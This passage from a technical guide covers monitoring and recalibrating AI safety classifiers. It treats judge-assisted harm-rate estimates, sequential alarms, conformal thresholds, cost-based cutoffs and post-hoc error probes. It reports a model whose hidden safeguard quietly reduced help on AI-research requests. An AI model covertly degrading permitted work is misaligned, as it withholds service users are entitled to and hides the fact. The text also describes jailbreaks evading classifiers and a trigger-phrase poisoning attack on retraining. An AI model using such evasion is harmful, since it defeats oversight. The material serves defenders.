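For example, suppose the judge marks 3.0% of 10,000 allowed items harmful. Of another 500 items, it marks 3.2% harmful and people mark 2.4%. The judge's rate is 0.8 percentage points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2%. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this correction doesn't require separate estimates of how often the judge raises false alarms and misses harm.

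The correction works even for a bad judge, but a bad judge makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

so it depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree about individual items. In the example, the judge marked 16 of the 500 items harmful and people marked 12, but they may not have marked the same ones:

| Items both marked harmful | Items they disagreed on | Margin of error, full correction | Margin of error, best weight |
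|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 4 | ±0.85 points | ±0.72 points |
| 10 | 8 | ±1.16 points | ±0.96 points |
| 6 | 16 | ±1.60 points | ±1.23 points |

The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of ±1.34 points. In the last row, the estimate is worse with the judge than without it.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, w, based on how useful its labels are. The estimate becomes w times the judge's rate on the large sample, plus the average of y − wf on the small sample. A weight of 0 removes the judge's labels from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. The best weights for the three rows are about 0.72, 0.59 and 0.35.

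If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the correction can save at most half of the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) derived this limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* and found that the savings in practice were even smaller. Their result is about evaluating models, but a judge that is no better than the safety classifier at recognising harm probably won't save a provider many labels either.

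### How much sooner does the alarm come?

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however bad the judge is. The monitor needs some human labels at every step, and it must set the judge's weight using only earlier data.

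The experiments used one human label and 15 judge labels per step. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the photographs that an image classifier was sorting. The true error rate crossed the alarm line at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only version at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels of the shifted data, never raised an alarm.

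In another experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate exceeded the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for human labels alone. Better judges helped more. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and an adjustable weight, the alarm came at step 450 on average, which cut the delay after the error rate exceeded the limit from about 250 steps to 170. With the weakest judge and a fixed weight of 1, the alarm came at step 528, almost no earlier than with human labels alone.

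In runs with no harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. The main experiments allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25%, which is high for a safety team, and a stricter limit would lengthen detection delays. The error rates were also far higher than the rate of missed harm in most safety traffic, so these experiments don't show how long a provider would take to detect a rise.

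### One calibrated threshold

These monitors detect a trend across many exchanges but don't identify which ones to stop. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses labels for this. As a model writes, a second model, the verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

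The provider uses labelled examples to set the threshold. If it wants to miss at most 5% of harmful conversations on average and has 99 harmful examples, it can choose a threshold that misses up to four of them. The rule adds one to both the number of misses and the number of examples, and (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is 5%. The provider can limit false alarms the same way, using safe examples.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the single threshold with more complex monitors that learn how the verifier's estimates change over a conversation. On mathematics problems, the single threshold caught wrong solutions on average about halfway through. The complex monitors caught more of them, but much later. On harmful conversations, the single threshold also raised alarms earlier, and on one of the two datasets it caught the most harm.

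The choice of verifier mattered more than the complexity of the monitor. A verifier trained to spot harm word by word let the monitor catch nearly all harmful outputs in its dataset. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, the monitors caught less than 80% of successful attacks in red-teaming conversations. On mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. With false alarms limited to about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%.

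The monitor inherits the verifier's weaknesses, including any vulnerability to attack, and it does not account for the possibility that the verifier's estimates depend on how much of the output the model has generated. The guarantee also holds only if the labelled examples come from the same distribution as live traffic. A provider that calibrates a threshold this way therefore still needs risk tracking to detect when the calibration no longer holds.

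### How many labels does a doubling take?

Suppose 0.1% of allowed exchanges are harmful and the share doubles to 0.2%. If the provider knows the old share exactly and labels 9,000 randomly chosen exchanges, it should expect nine harmful ones before the change and 18 after it. An alarm set at 15 or more harmful exchanges would go off by chance about 4% of the time and detect the doubling about 79% of the time.

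Detecting the doubling takes four and a half days at 2,000 random labels a day, but three months at 100 a day. In the illustrative traffic, the doubling means about 1,000 more harmful exchanges get through each day, or about 90,000 over three months.

A provider that checks continuously can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The best betting test for this exact doubling typically takes about 7,700 labels. Running bounds that don't assume a particular rise take longer, and Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the labels-only version:

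labels needed ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

δ is the allowed chance of a false alarm, Δ is how far the true rate exceeds the alarm line, and v is the variance of one label. The provider chooses λ between 0 and 1 in advance. With δ = 0.05, Δ = 0.001, v = 0.002 and the best λ, about 0.33, the formula gives 15,800 labels.

Adding a judge can increase that number because the correction can push a single estimate below 0 or above 1, so the running bound has to allow for a wider range of values. The table includes a judge that catches 90% of harmful exchanges, wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful, and labels 15 exchanges for each human label.

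| Method | Human labels to detect a doubling |
|---|---:|
| One test with a fixed sample | 9,000 |
| Betting test designed for this doubling | 7,700 |
| Running bound, human labels only | 15,800 |
| Running bound with the judge at full weight | 19,200 |
| Running bound with the judge at a weight of 0.6 | 13,400 |
| Betting test, baseline estimated from 20,000 labels | 60,000 |

In the last row, the tolerance is zero, but the alarm line is still 0.154% because the baseline is uncertain, so the provider has to distinguish 0.2% from 0.154% instead of from 0.1%, which is harder. The provider should therefore collect a large baseline sample before it needs one.

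Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. If reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless exchanges harmful, the measured rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3% instead of from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the betting test with a known baseline needs about 13,800 labels instead of 7,700.

### Choosing which exchanges to label

Detecting a doubling in the rate of harm takes far fewer labels where harm is already common. In the illustrative audit, 10% of near misses were harmful, and detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 70 labels. This is the best statistical argument for monitoring near misses separately, but it applies only if the new harmful cases fall within the near-miss score band.

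A separate test for each group can also detect changes that a pooled test misses. Li simulated a fall in answer quality confined to one topic, on a measure where a low-cost AI judge couldn't detect it. A pooled monitor never detected the fall, even when a better judge labelled 30% of the items, but a monitor with a test for each topic did. Splitting a 5% false-alarm limit across 13 harm categories would raise the number of labels each betting test needs by about 86%, which is worth accepting if the harm is concentrated in one category.

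The judge can also help choose exchanges for human review. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sends an item to people more often when its human label is hard to predict, then weights the labels by the inverse of the selection probability, as in the audit sample. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

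Labelling mainly uncertain items can backfire when the judge is confident. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, studied tests of whether an update had made a model more accurate. The usual allocation rarely labels items the judge is sure about, so a label that contradicts the judge on one of them gets a very large weight. The test has to bet cautiously to allow for such a label, even if one never appears. In their experiments, improving the judge from 93.3% to 99.9% accuracy increased the number of labels this allocation required.

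A confident harmful label from the judge damages a test for rising harm if the exchange turns out to be harmless. Reviewers should therefore check these labels often, even though most of the checks will seem redundant. They can leave exchanges unlabelled when the judge assigns zero probability of harm without causing false alarms, but the test will then miss any harm in those exchanges.

### When the judge and the classifier miss the same thing

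A judge is least useful when a new jailbreak gets past both it and the safety classifier. Suppose the jailbreak adds 1,000 harmful exchanges a day and the judge marks them all harmless, so the harm rate it reports doesn't rise. The corrected estimate is still unbiased, because reviewers will find some of these exchanges in their random sample, but all the evidence of the rise comes from human labels. The provider again needs thousands of those labels, and it would miss the rise if it had replaced its reviewers with the judge.

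AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. If their error rates were equal, averaging the ten would reduce random error only as much as averaging three or four independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model.

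Using another company's model as the judge may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more shared errors between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found judges from different providers about as correlated as those from the same one. More accurate models also shared more errors in the 2025 study, so a more accurate judge won't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Neither paper measured whether judges share the blind spots of safety classifiers. A provider can measure this by running the judge on confirmed misses that reviewers found through random sampling and counting how many the judge also misses.

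The correction also has to be current. In the earlier example, the judge's rate was 0.8 points too high. Suppose a popular new topic causes more false alarms and raises that rate from 3.0% to 3.8%. A provider that keeps subtracting 0.8 would report a rise from 2.2% to 3.0% even though harm hadn't changed. The human-labeled sample should come from the same traffic and the same version of the judge as the judge's sample.

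### Late labels and very rare harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test allows labels to arrive in delayed batches. A two-week delay leaves the false-alarm guarantee intact but delays any alarm by two weeks. Uneven delays are a bigger problem. A reviewer can clear a recipe in seconds, but a chemistry question may wait a week for a specialist. If the provider counts labels as they arrive, it counts the easy, harmless cases first, and the rate of missed harm looks too low. The provider should add a day's sample to the test only when all of that day's labels are in.

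Tests based on random labels are impractical when harm is very rare. The number of labelled items needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). In its example, a coding model occasionally writes a comparison whose running time can leak information, and measuring whether fine-tuning made this rarer would take a few hundred thousand outputs.

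If one allowed exchange in a million gives serious help with a biological weapon, detecting a doubling would take about nine million labels instead of 9,000. Reviewers would have to label every exchange the illustrative provider handles in nine days. By the time the test detected the doubling, they would already have found more than a dozen such exchanges, and the first should have been enough to start an investigation.

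## Changing the threshold, the calibration or the classifier

A provider that finds too much harm getting through can move the threshold, refit the map from scores to probabilities, or retrain the classifier. The classifier's scores rank exchanges from riskiest to safest. Moving the threshold changes how far down that ranking the provider blocks. Refitting the map changes the probability assigned to each exchange but not the order. To change the order, the provider has to retrain or replace the classifier.

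An audit helps show whether to change the threshold, the calibration or the classifier. If near misses are often harmful and exchanges with lower scores rarely are, the classifier ranks exchanges well and the threshold is probably too high. If exchanges scoring around 0.6 are harmful only 10% of the time, as in the illustrative audit, the calibration is wrong, which matters if anyone treats the score as a probability. If harmful exchanges are scattered among the low scores, no threshold will separate them from the harmless ones, and the classifier needs retraining.

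### The cost rule

Suppose a false positive costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an exchange has a probability p of being harmful, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and allowing it costs p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the provider should block anything with more than a 1 in 51 (about 2%) chance of being harmful. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 in 201 (about 0.5%).

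Here is the rule applied to the two middle bands of the illustrative audit:

| Score | Share harmful | Harmful exchanges caught per day | False positives added per day | Worth blocking if a miss costs more than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 10% | 400 | 3,600 | 9 false positives |
| 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 1% | 450 | 44,550 | 99 false positives |

If a missed harmful exchange is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the provider should block only the upper band, which catches 400 more harmful exchanges a day and adds 3,600 false positives. If it is 200 times as bad, the provider should block both bands, which catches 850 more a day and adds 48,150 false positives.

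The decision about the upper band is fairly safe, because the audit's confidence interval of 290 to 510 harmful exchanges puts the break-even ratio between about 7 and 13, well below 50. For the lower band, the interval was 165 to 970, so the break-even ratio could be from about 45 to 270, and both decisions about that band could be wrong. Labeling more exchanges from the lower band would help more than further argument about how to weigh the errors against each other.

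Nobody knows how bad a miss is, but a provider can also apply the rule in reverse. If it allows the whole near-miss band, it is acting as if a miss were less than nine times as bad as a false positive, and its managers can ask whether they believe that. How bad each error is also depends on the type of harm and on what happens when a request is blocked. Rerouting a student's question to a weaker model inconveniences the student less than refusing to answer it, so rerouting justifies a lower threshold.

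### From scores to probabilities

A calibration map gives each score its own probability, instead of one for the whole band. Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

Here z is the logit of the score s, ln(s / (1 − s)). The provider chooses the a and b that make its collected labels most likely.

As a rough illustration, suppose that exchanges scoring 0.65, the middle of the upper band, are harmful 10% of the time and those scoring 0.3, the middle of the lower band, are harmful 1% of the time. The curve through these two points has a = 1.64 and b = −3.21. It reaches 2% at a score of 0.39 and 0.5% at a score of 0.22. With a cost ratio of 50, the provider would block from 0.39 upwards instead of from 0.5. With a ratio of 200, it would block from 0.22 instead of from 0.1. A real fit would use the score and label of every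 reviewed exchange.

Isotonic regression drops the assumption of an S-shape and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It starts from the observed harm rates and averages neighbouring score bands whose rates are out of order. If three successive bands with equal numbers of labels have harm rates of 2%, 1% and 6%, it assigns 1.5% to the first two and leaves the third at 6%. Because it is more flexible than Platt scaling, it needs more labels. With only 46 harmful exchanges found below the threshold, as in the illustrative audit, Platt scaling is the safer choice.

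Neither map reverses the order of any two exchanges, so the provider can keep blocking exactly what it blocked before by converting the threshold too. If it installs the new map but leaves the threshold at 0.8, it will accidentally loosen the filter. On the curve above, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to an old score of 0.94, so every exchange with an old score between 0.80 and 0.94 would now go through.

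In *Safety-Flag*, Hu measured how much temperature scaling reduces calibration error. The method divides the logit by a single constant, which pulls overconfident probabilities towards 50%. Hu used six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public datasets. On average, the models were 94% confident and 74% accurate. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing any decisions. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items both before and after the correction.

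About half of Hu's items were harmful, compared with about 0.155% of the illustrative traffic. A map fitted on a balanced test set would therefore greatly overstate the risk in live traffic. If harmful exchanges look the same in both settings, and harmless ones do too, the provider can correct for this by dividing the odds by about 640, which turns a probability of 99% on the test set into 13%. The provider could avoid that assumption by fitting the map on labels from its own traffic.

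### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control skips the probabilities and chooses a threshold directly from labelled examples. The provider defines a loss for each example, such as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and picks a limit α for the average loss. It then takes the highest threshold at which

(total loss on the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The 1 added to the numerator is the largest possible loss on the next, unseen example. Adding it keeps the expected loss on that example at or below α, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Schirmer and colleagues use this rule in their safety monitor.

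The guarantee assumes that the loss never falls as the threshold rises, which is true of misses. It also assumes that the labelled examples and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An audit sample can easily break this second assumption. The illustrative audit found 746 harmful exchanges, of which 46 scored below 0.8. The formula gives (46 + 1) / (746 + 1), an apparent miss rate of at most 6.3%, while the audit's weighted estimate was 55%. The formula's figure is too low because reviewers read every blocked exchange but only one in 10 near misses and one in 75 exchanges in the band below. Simple random sampling would avoid this bias, but collecting 100 harmful examples that way would take about 65,000 labels.

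Attackers break exchangeability too, because they change their requests once the threshold is set. Reweighting the examples to match new traffic is one remedy, though in Leong's tests it often failed without raising an error. The guarantee is also an average over all harmful exchanges, so a 5% miss rate could mean 1% in most categories and 40% in a small one.

### When the policy changes

Deployers often want a stricter or looser filter, and they can try to get one by moving the threshold. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using a new benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, each labelled as benign or as low, moderate, high or extreme in severity. The strict policy accepts only benign items, the moderate policy also accepts low severity, and the loose policy accepts everything up to moderate severity.

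Performance still varied widely between policies after each open-source classifier's threshold was refitted for each policy on separate validation data. On prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 83.0 under the strict policy and 67.1 under the loose one, a relative fall of 19%. The score for WildGuard, another open classifier, fell from 78.8 to 59.2.

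Part of that fall comes from how F1 works. Half of the benchmark's items count as harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to drop when harmful items are rarer. If a classifier caught 80% of harmful items and flagged 16% of harmless ones under both policies, its F1 would fall from about 82 under the strict policy to 70 under the loose one. But the rarity of harmful items can't explain the results on responses, where Qwen3Guard did worst under the strict policy. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.67 under the strict policy on both prompts and responses, which is exactly what a filter would get by flagging everything, so the tuning had apparently found no better threshold for that policy.

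The likely reason is that these classifiers were trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so their scores reflect confidence that an item breaks the rules. An obvious but mild insult can score 0.99, while a veiled request for something dangerous scores 0.6. Raising the threshold then lets the dangerous request through before the insult.

Ding and colleagues trained a classifier, FlexGuard, to score severity from 0 to 100. A language model scored the training examples using a written rubric, and the researchers adjusted any score that conflicted with the original label. They trained FlexGuard to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that grew as its score approached the target. With tuned thresholds, its F1 on prompts was 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3 under the strict, moderate and loose policies. The lowest F1 for a version trained only on binary safe/unsafe labels was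 59.5. A provider that wants to offer adjustable filters should record severity during its audits, because it can't recover severity later from binary labels.

### The same catches from half the flags

OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in the company's evaluation on user-uploaded images, the classifier would have flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore have been about twice as likely to show abuse.

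Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images for review, of which 300 were abusive. The new one flags 520 and still finds 300, so false positives drop from 700 to 220. Finding 300 abusive images with only 520 flags requires a better ranking. Raising the old tool's threshold until it flagged only 520 images would also have cut false positives, but it would have missed every abusive image that the tool ranked below the first 520.

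Two tools that find the same number of images may find different ones, and the count leaves out abuse that both missed. Results can also differ sharply between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, which other developers of such classifiers don't report. A provider that checked only the total before accepting an update would miss a gap like this.

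When two classifiers make different kinds of errors, a provider can compare their expected costs per exchange with a formula that Hu uses:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of traffic that is harmful, and λ is the number of false positives that count as much as one miss. With π at 1% and λ at 10, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest weighted error of Hu's six general-purpose models, about 0.15 per item. It missed 54% of harmful items but raised few false alarms. Blocking nothing would have given a weighted error of 0.10, so a provider should include that option in the comparison.

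### Predicting when the classifier is wrong

Retraining a classifier takes computing power and can make it worse at things it did well. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small layer that estimates whether each of the classifier's verdicts is wrong.

The layer reads the classifier's internal state, a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers. It has a separate linear probe and Platt scaling for each type of verdict, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. If the estimated probability that the verdict is wrong exceeds 50%, the system reverses it.

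Sandoval and Topcu trained the probes on labels from GPT-5-Nano, which judged each item against a written policy. They tested three classifiers on two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The layer recovered between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed:

| Classifier and dataset | Verdicts that match the policy | Missed harm recovered | Recovered from the score alone | Harmless items blocked |
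|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70.3% | 22.4% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38.3% | 5.9% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 80.6% | 69.9% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29.1% | 3.1% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 54.6% | 44.5% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

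Separate probes outperformed a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons. Separate calibration added almost nothing once the probes were separate. A shared probe has to use one combination of features for both kinds of error, and rescaling its output afterwards can't change that combination.

The score-only column matters most for near misses. Probes given only the classifier's confidence score recovered far less of the missed harm, and almost none in WildGuard's case. Many misses had confident "safe" verdicts, so they would lie far below the near-miss band. The classifier's internal state still held evidence of the harm. A provider that runs its own classifier can read that state, but a deployer that receives only scores through an API can't.

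"Wrong" here means GPT-5-Nano disagreed. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against the datasets' human labels instead, agreement rose in four of the six combinations and fell in two. WildGuard's agreement on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. The layer makes a classifier agree more with whoever supplied the labels, even where those labels are mistaken.

Reversing verdicts at 50% also treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad. Under the cost rule, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the provider would reverse a "safe" verdict whenever the chance of harm exceeded 2%. The probes' average calibration error was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, which hardly matters at 50% but is large next to a 2% cutoff. The provider would have to check the calibration again at low probabilities.

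### Ten simulated campaigns

The same estimates can reveal drift, because a run of "safe" verdicts that look wrong suggests something new is getting through. To test this, Sandoval and Topcu left ten harm categories out of the probes' training data and injected them one at a time into traffic that Llama Guard 3 was filtering. The first 2,000 items were ordinary traffic, and over the next 19,000 items the injected share rose steadily from zero to 30%.

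The monitor detected all ten campaigns in all ten runs of each, at a median attack rate (the share of arriving items that came from the injected category) of 11.5%. About 400 of those items would have arrived by then. It raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams with no campaign. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor on the classifier's scores detected all the campaigns slightly later, at a rate of 13.4%, but with no false alarms, so the new monitor isn't clearly better at detection. In the illustrative traffic, a campaign at 11.5% would be 115,000 exchanges a day. An attack a hundredth of that size would be serious, and the experiment doesn't show that either monitor would detect it.

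After an alarm, the system labels 300 recent items, refits its probes and tests them on a separate set of 300. The update passes if, compared with their levels before the campaign, recall is no more than five percentage points lower and the share of harmless items blocked is no more than five points higher. If it fails, the system labels more items, for up to four rounds in total.

This worked in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt, with a median of 600 labels including the test set. When Sandoval and Topcu let the audit grow until they ran out of data, at 1,817 to 3,720 labels, 87 of the 100 episodes passed, so the extra labels helped only modestly.

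"Repaired" overstates the improvement in some of these cases. Of the 79 accepted updates, 44 improved recall, 27 left it unchanged and eight reduced it, and the median gain was 1.4 points. An update could pass just because the campaign had done little damage. The test was also noisy, since recall estimated from 300 labels had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance.

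Sandoval and Topcu tried retraining as a last resort, on one episode that had failed every test. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on 480 labels raised its recall from 76% to 83%, but also raised the share of harmless items it blocked from 4.7% to 7.5%. This share was over the limit in four of five training runs. Refitting the probes on the fine-tuned classifier brought all five runs within the limits on a larger test set of 2,820 items. The original classifier with refitted probes also passed that larger test, so the small test set had caused the failure and the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

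Repeated repairs created another problem, because after each one the monitor used the traffic at the time of the alarm as its new baseline. Of five sequences of consecutive campaigns, three ended with a failed repair and two with a campaign that raised no alarm because the baseline already contained so much attack material. A provider should keep its original baseline alongside the updated one.

### Learning from what got through

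Near misses look like useful training examples because the classifier found them hard. In *RAG-Safe*, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026) combined extra training examples close to the boundary with more varied reference examples and a threshold that favours recall. On a small test set, recall rose from 0.44 to about 0.56 without a loss of accuracy. They made all three changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much the boundary examples contributed.

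Training on the near-miss band alone can make a classifier worse. Suppose the word "toxin" appears in most near misses, both harmful and harmless. It doesn't help distinguish them within the band, so the retrained classifier may stop using it, even though it is one of the better signs that an exchange deserves attention. The training data would also lack the harmful exchanges that scored far below the band, at 0.02 for example. The provider should mix labelled near misses with blocked exchanges and a random sample of everything else.

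A worse mistake is to treat every unreviewed exchange as safe. In the illustrative audit, the classifier let through an estimated 850 harmful exchanges a day, and reviewers found 46 of them. If the provider trains on the day's traffic and labels the rest of the allowed exchanges "safe", about 800 harmful examples will be mislabeled and 746 will be labeled correctly. The classifier would learn to repeat its own misses, which would then look like correct decisions in the next day's logs.

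Attackers can also plant training data. Someone who wants the classifier to treat a phrase such as "for my veterinary toxicology exam" as harmless could send a thousand harmless questions that contain it and score just below the threshold. The illustrative provider would then have 5,000 near misses that day instead of 4,000, and a random sample of 400 would include about 80 planted ones. Reviewers would correctly label these harmless, so checking the labels wouldn't expose the attack. The retrained classifier may then give lower scores to any request containing the phrase, including the dangerous one that the attacker sends next.

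The provider can limit how many training examples come from one account or from a cluster of similar texts. These limits should apply only to training data, because the audit sample must represent actual traffic. Before release, the provider can list the phrases whose scores fell most and add them to known harmful requests to see whether those requests now get past the classifier.

Even a sound update changes the traffic it was built for, because users react to it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would block 400 more harmful exchanges a day if users didn't change their behavior. If half of those users rephrase their requests and succeed, the provider prevents only 200, while the 3,600 false positives remain, so the break-even cost ratio doubles from 9 to 18. Harmless users adapt too. A chemistry teacher who keeps getting blocked may start using vague wording, which makes ordinary questions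 look more like evasion. Tests run before the release can't measure either reaction, so the provider needs a new random audit soon after each update.

### Accepting an update

Every update should pass a test on labelled exchanges that nobody used to train, calibrate or choose it. If near-copies, such as 50 versions of one jailbreak, appear in both the test set and the data used for the update, the classifier can pass by recognising them. Salinas-Medina and Liu avoided this by splitting the original texts first and keeping each paraphrase in the same set as its original.

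The test set needs enough harmful exchanges to measure recall. A random sample of 300 exchanges from the illustrative traffic would probably contain none. If recall is around 50%, measuring it to within five points takes nearly 400 harmful examples, and each language or category that the provider wants to check separately needs as many again. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a bad update passes. If each bad update has a 10% chance of passing by luck, four independent attempts give a 34% chance that at least one does. The provider should therefore keep a separate test set unused until it has a final candidate.

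Shadow deployment then compares the two classifiers on live traffic. It takes fewer labels than a full audit because reviewers label only the exchanges on which the classifiers disagree. Suppose the new classifier would block 600 exchanges that the old one allowed, and allow 500 that the old one blocked. Reviewers label all 1,100 and find 150 harmful exchanges in the first group and 50 in the second. The new classifier therefore catches 100 more harmful exchanges, while the number of false positives stays the same because it adds 450 and removes 450. The provider learns this without estimating how much harm both classifiers miss. Shadow deployment can't show how users will react to the update, but the provider can test that by first releasing it to a small share of traffic.

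Rolling back is simple only if the provider has stored the classifier, the calibration map and the threshold together as one version. The provider should also decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as a given rise in confirmed misses, because after a release the people who built the update will have reasons to delay one. A rollback restores the previous filter but can't retract answers users have already received.

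That is a good reason to demand more evidence for loosening a filter than for tightening it. Another is that users will complain only about mistaken tightening. The provider could tighten on its best estimate, or even on a single severe miss, but loosen only when the upper limit on the harm rate is below the cost rule's cutoff. By the rule of three, if reviewers find no harm in a random sample of the exchanges to be released, the provider needs about 150 reviews to meet that condition at a cost ratio of 50, about 600 at a ratio of 200, and about 30,000 at a ratio of 10,000, which might be appropriate for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons.

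The objection to this asymmetry is that every alarm lowers the threshold, but few people have the time or the incentive to collect the evidence for raising it again, so harmless users gradually lose access. An emergency tightening should therefore have an expiry date, by which the provider has to label a random sample of the newly blocked exchanges and either confirm the change or reverse it. At a cost ratio of 50 or 200, labeling the sample takes a few days.

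## Why filters loosen over time

Most unsolicited feedback to a provider favours a looser filter, because users complain about false positives but rarely about misses. Unless the provider looks for misses, the complaints will gradually lead it to raise its threshold.

### Complaints and silence

In the illustrative audit, the filter blocked 300 harmless exchanges a day and let through an estimated 850 harmful ones. Suppose 5% of the false positives lead to a complaint and 0.1% of the misses lead to a report, perhaps from a researcher or a victim. The provider then receives 15 complaints a day and slightly less than one report, although misses are nearly three times as common as false positives.

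Now suppose the complaints persuade the provider to raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Of the 1,000 exchanges it used to block each day, 600 scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and 350 of those were harmful. (These figures are also invented.)

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positives per day | 300 | 50 |
| Complaints per day | 15 | 2.5 |
| Misses per day | 850 | 1,200 |
| Reports of misses per day | 0.85 | 1.2 |
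| Recall | 45% | 23% |

This is a bad trade because the provider has released 350 harmful exchanges in order to release 250 harmless ones. The cost rule would justify that only if a miss were less serious than a false positive. But complaints fall by five sixths immediately, while the provider receives about one extra report of a miss every three days. If reports arrive at random, it would need about seven weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Until then, the change looks like a success, and the next change is easier to approve.

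The loop slows as false positives become rarer, because 50 of them produce few complaints. It can start again when a new product or a new group of users causes more false positives.

Whenever someone proposes changing the threshold, the provider can put the audit's estimate of misses next to the complaint count. It can't correct for unreported misses by multiplying reports by 1,000, because it doesn't know what share of misses people report, and that share may jump when a newspaper writes about jailbreaks.

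Complaints also depend on users knowing that a filter exists. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less helpful on some requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. Two days later, after an outcry, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But users who don't know that a filter has acted can't report its mistakes. Its false positives therefore go unreported about as often as its misses, and a low complaint count is no evidence that they are rare.

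### A near-miss band that moves

Loosening is harder to notice if the provider defines near misses relative to the current threshold. Suppose it counts an exchange as a near miss if the score is less than 0.05 below the threshold, and raises the threshold in two steps. With invented counts that match the example above, its records would look like this:

| Threshold | Blocked per day | Near misses per day | Allowed at 0.80 or above | An exchange scoring 0.82 |
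|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | Blocked |
| 0.85 | 650 | 350 | 350 | Near miss |
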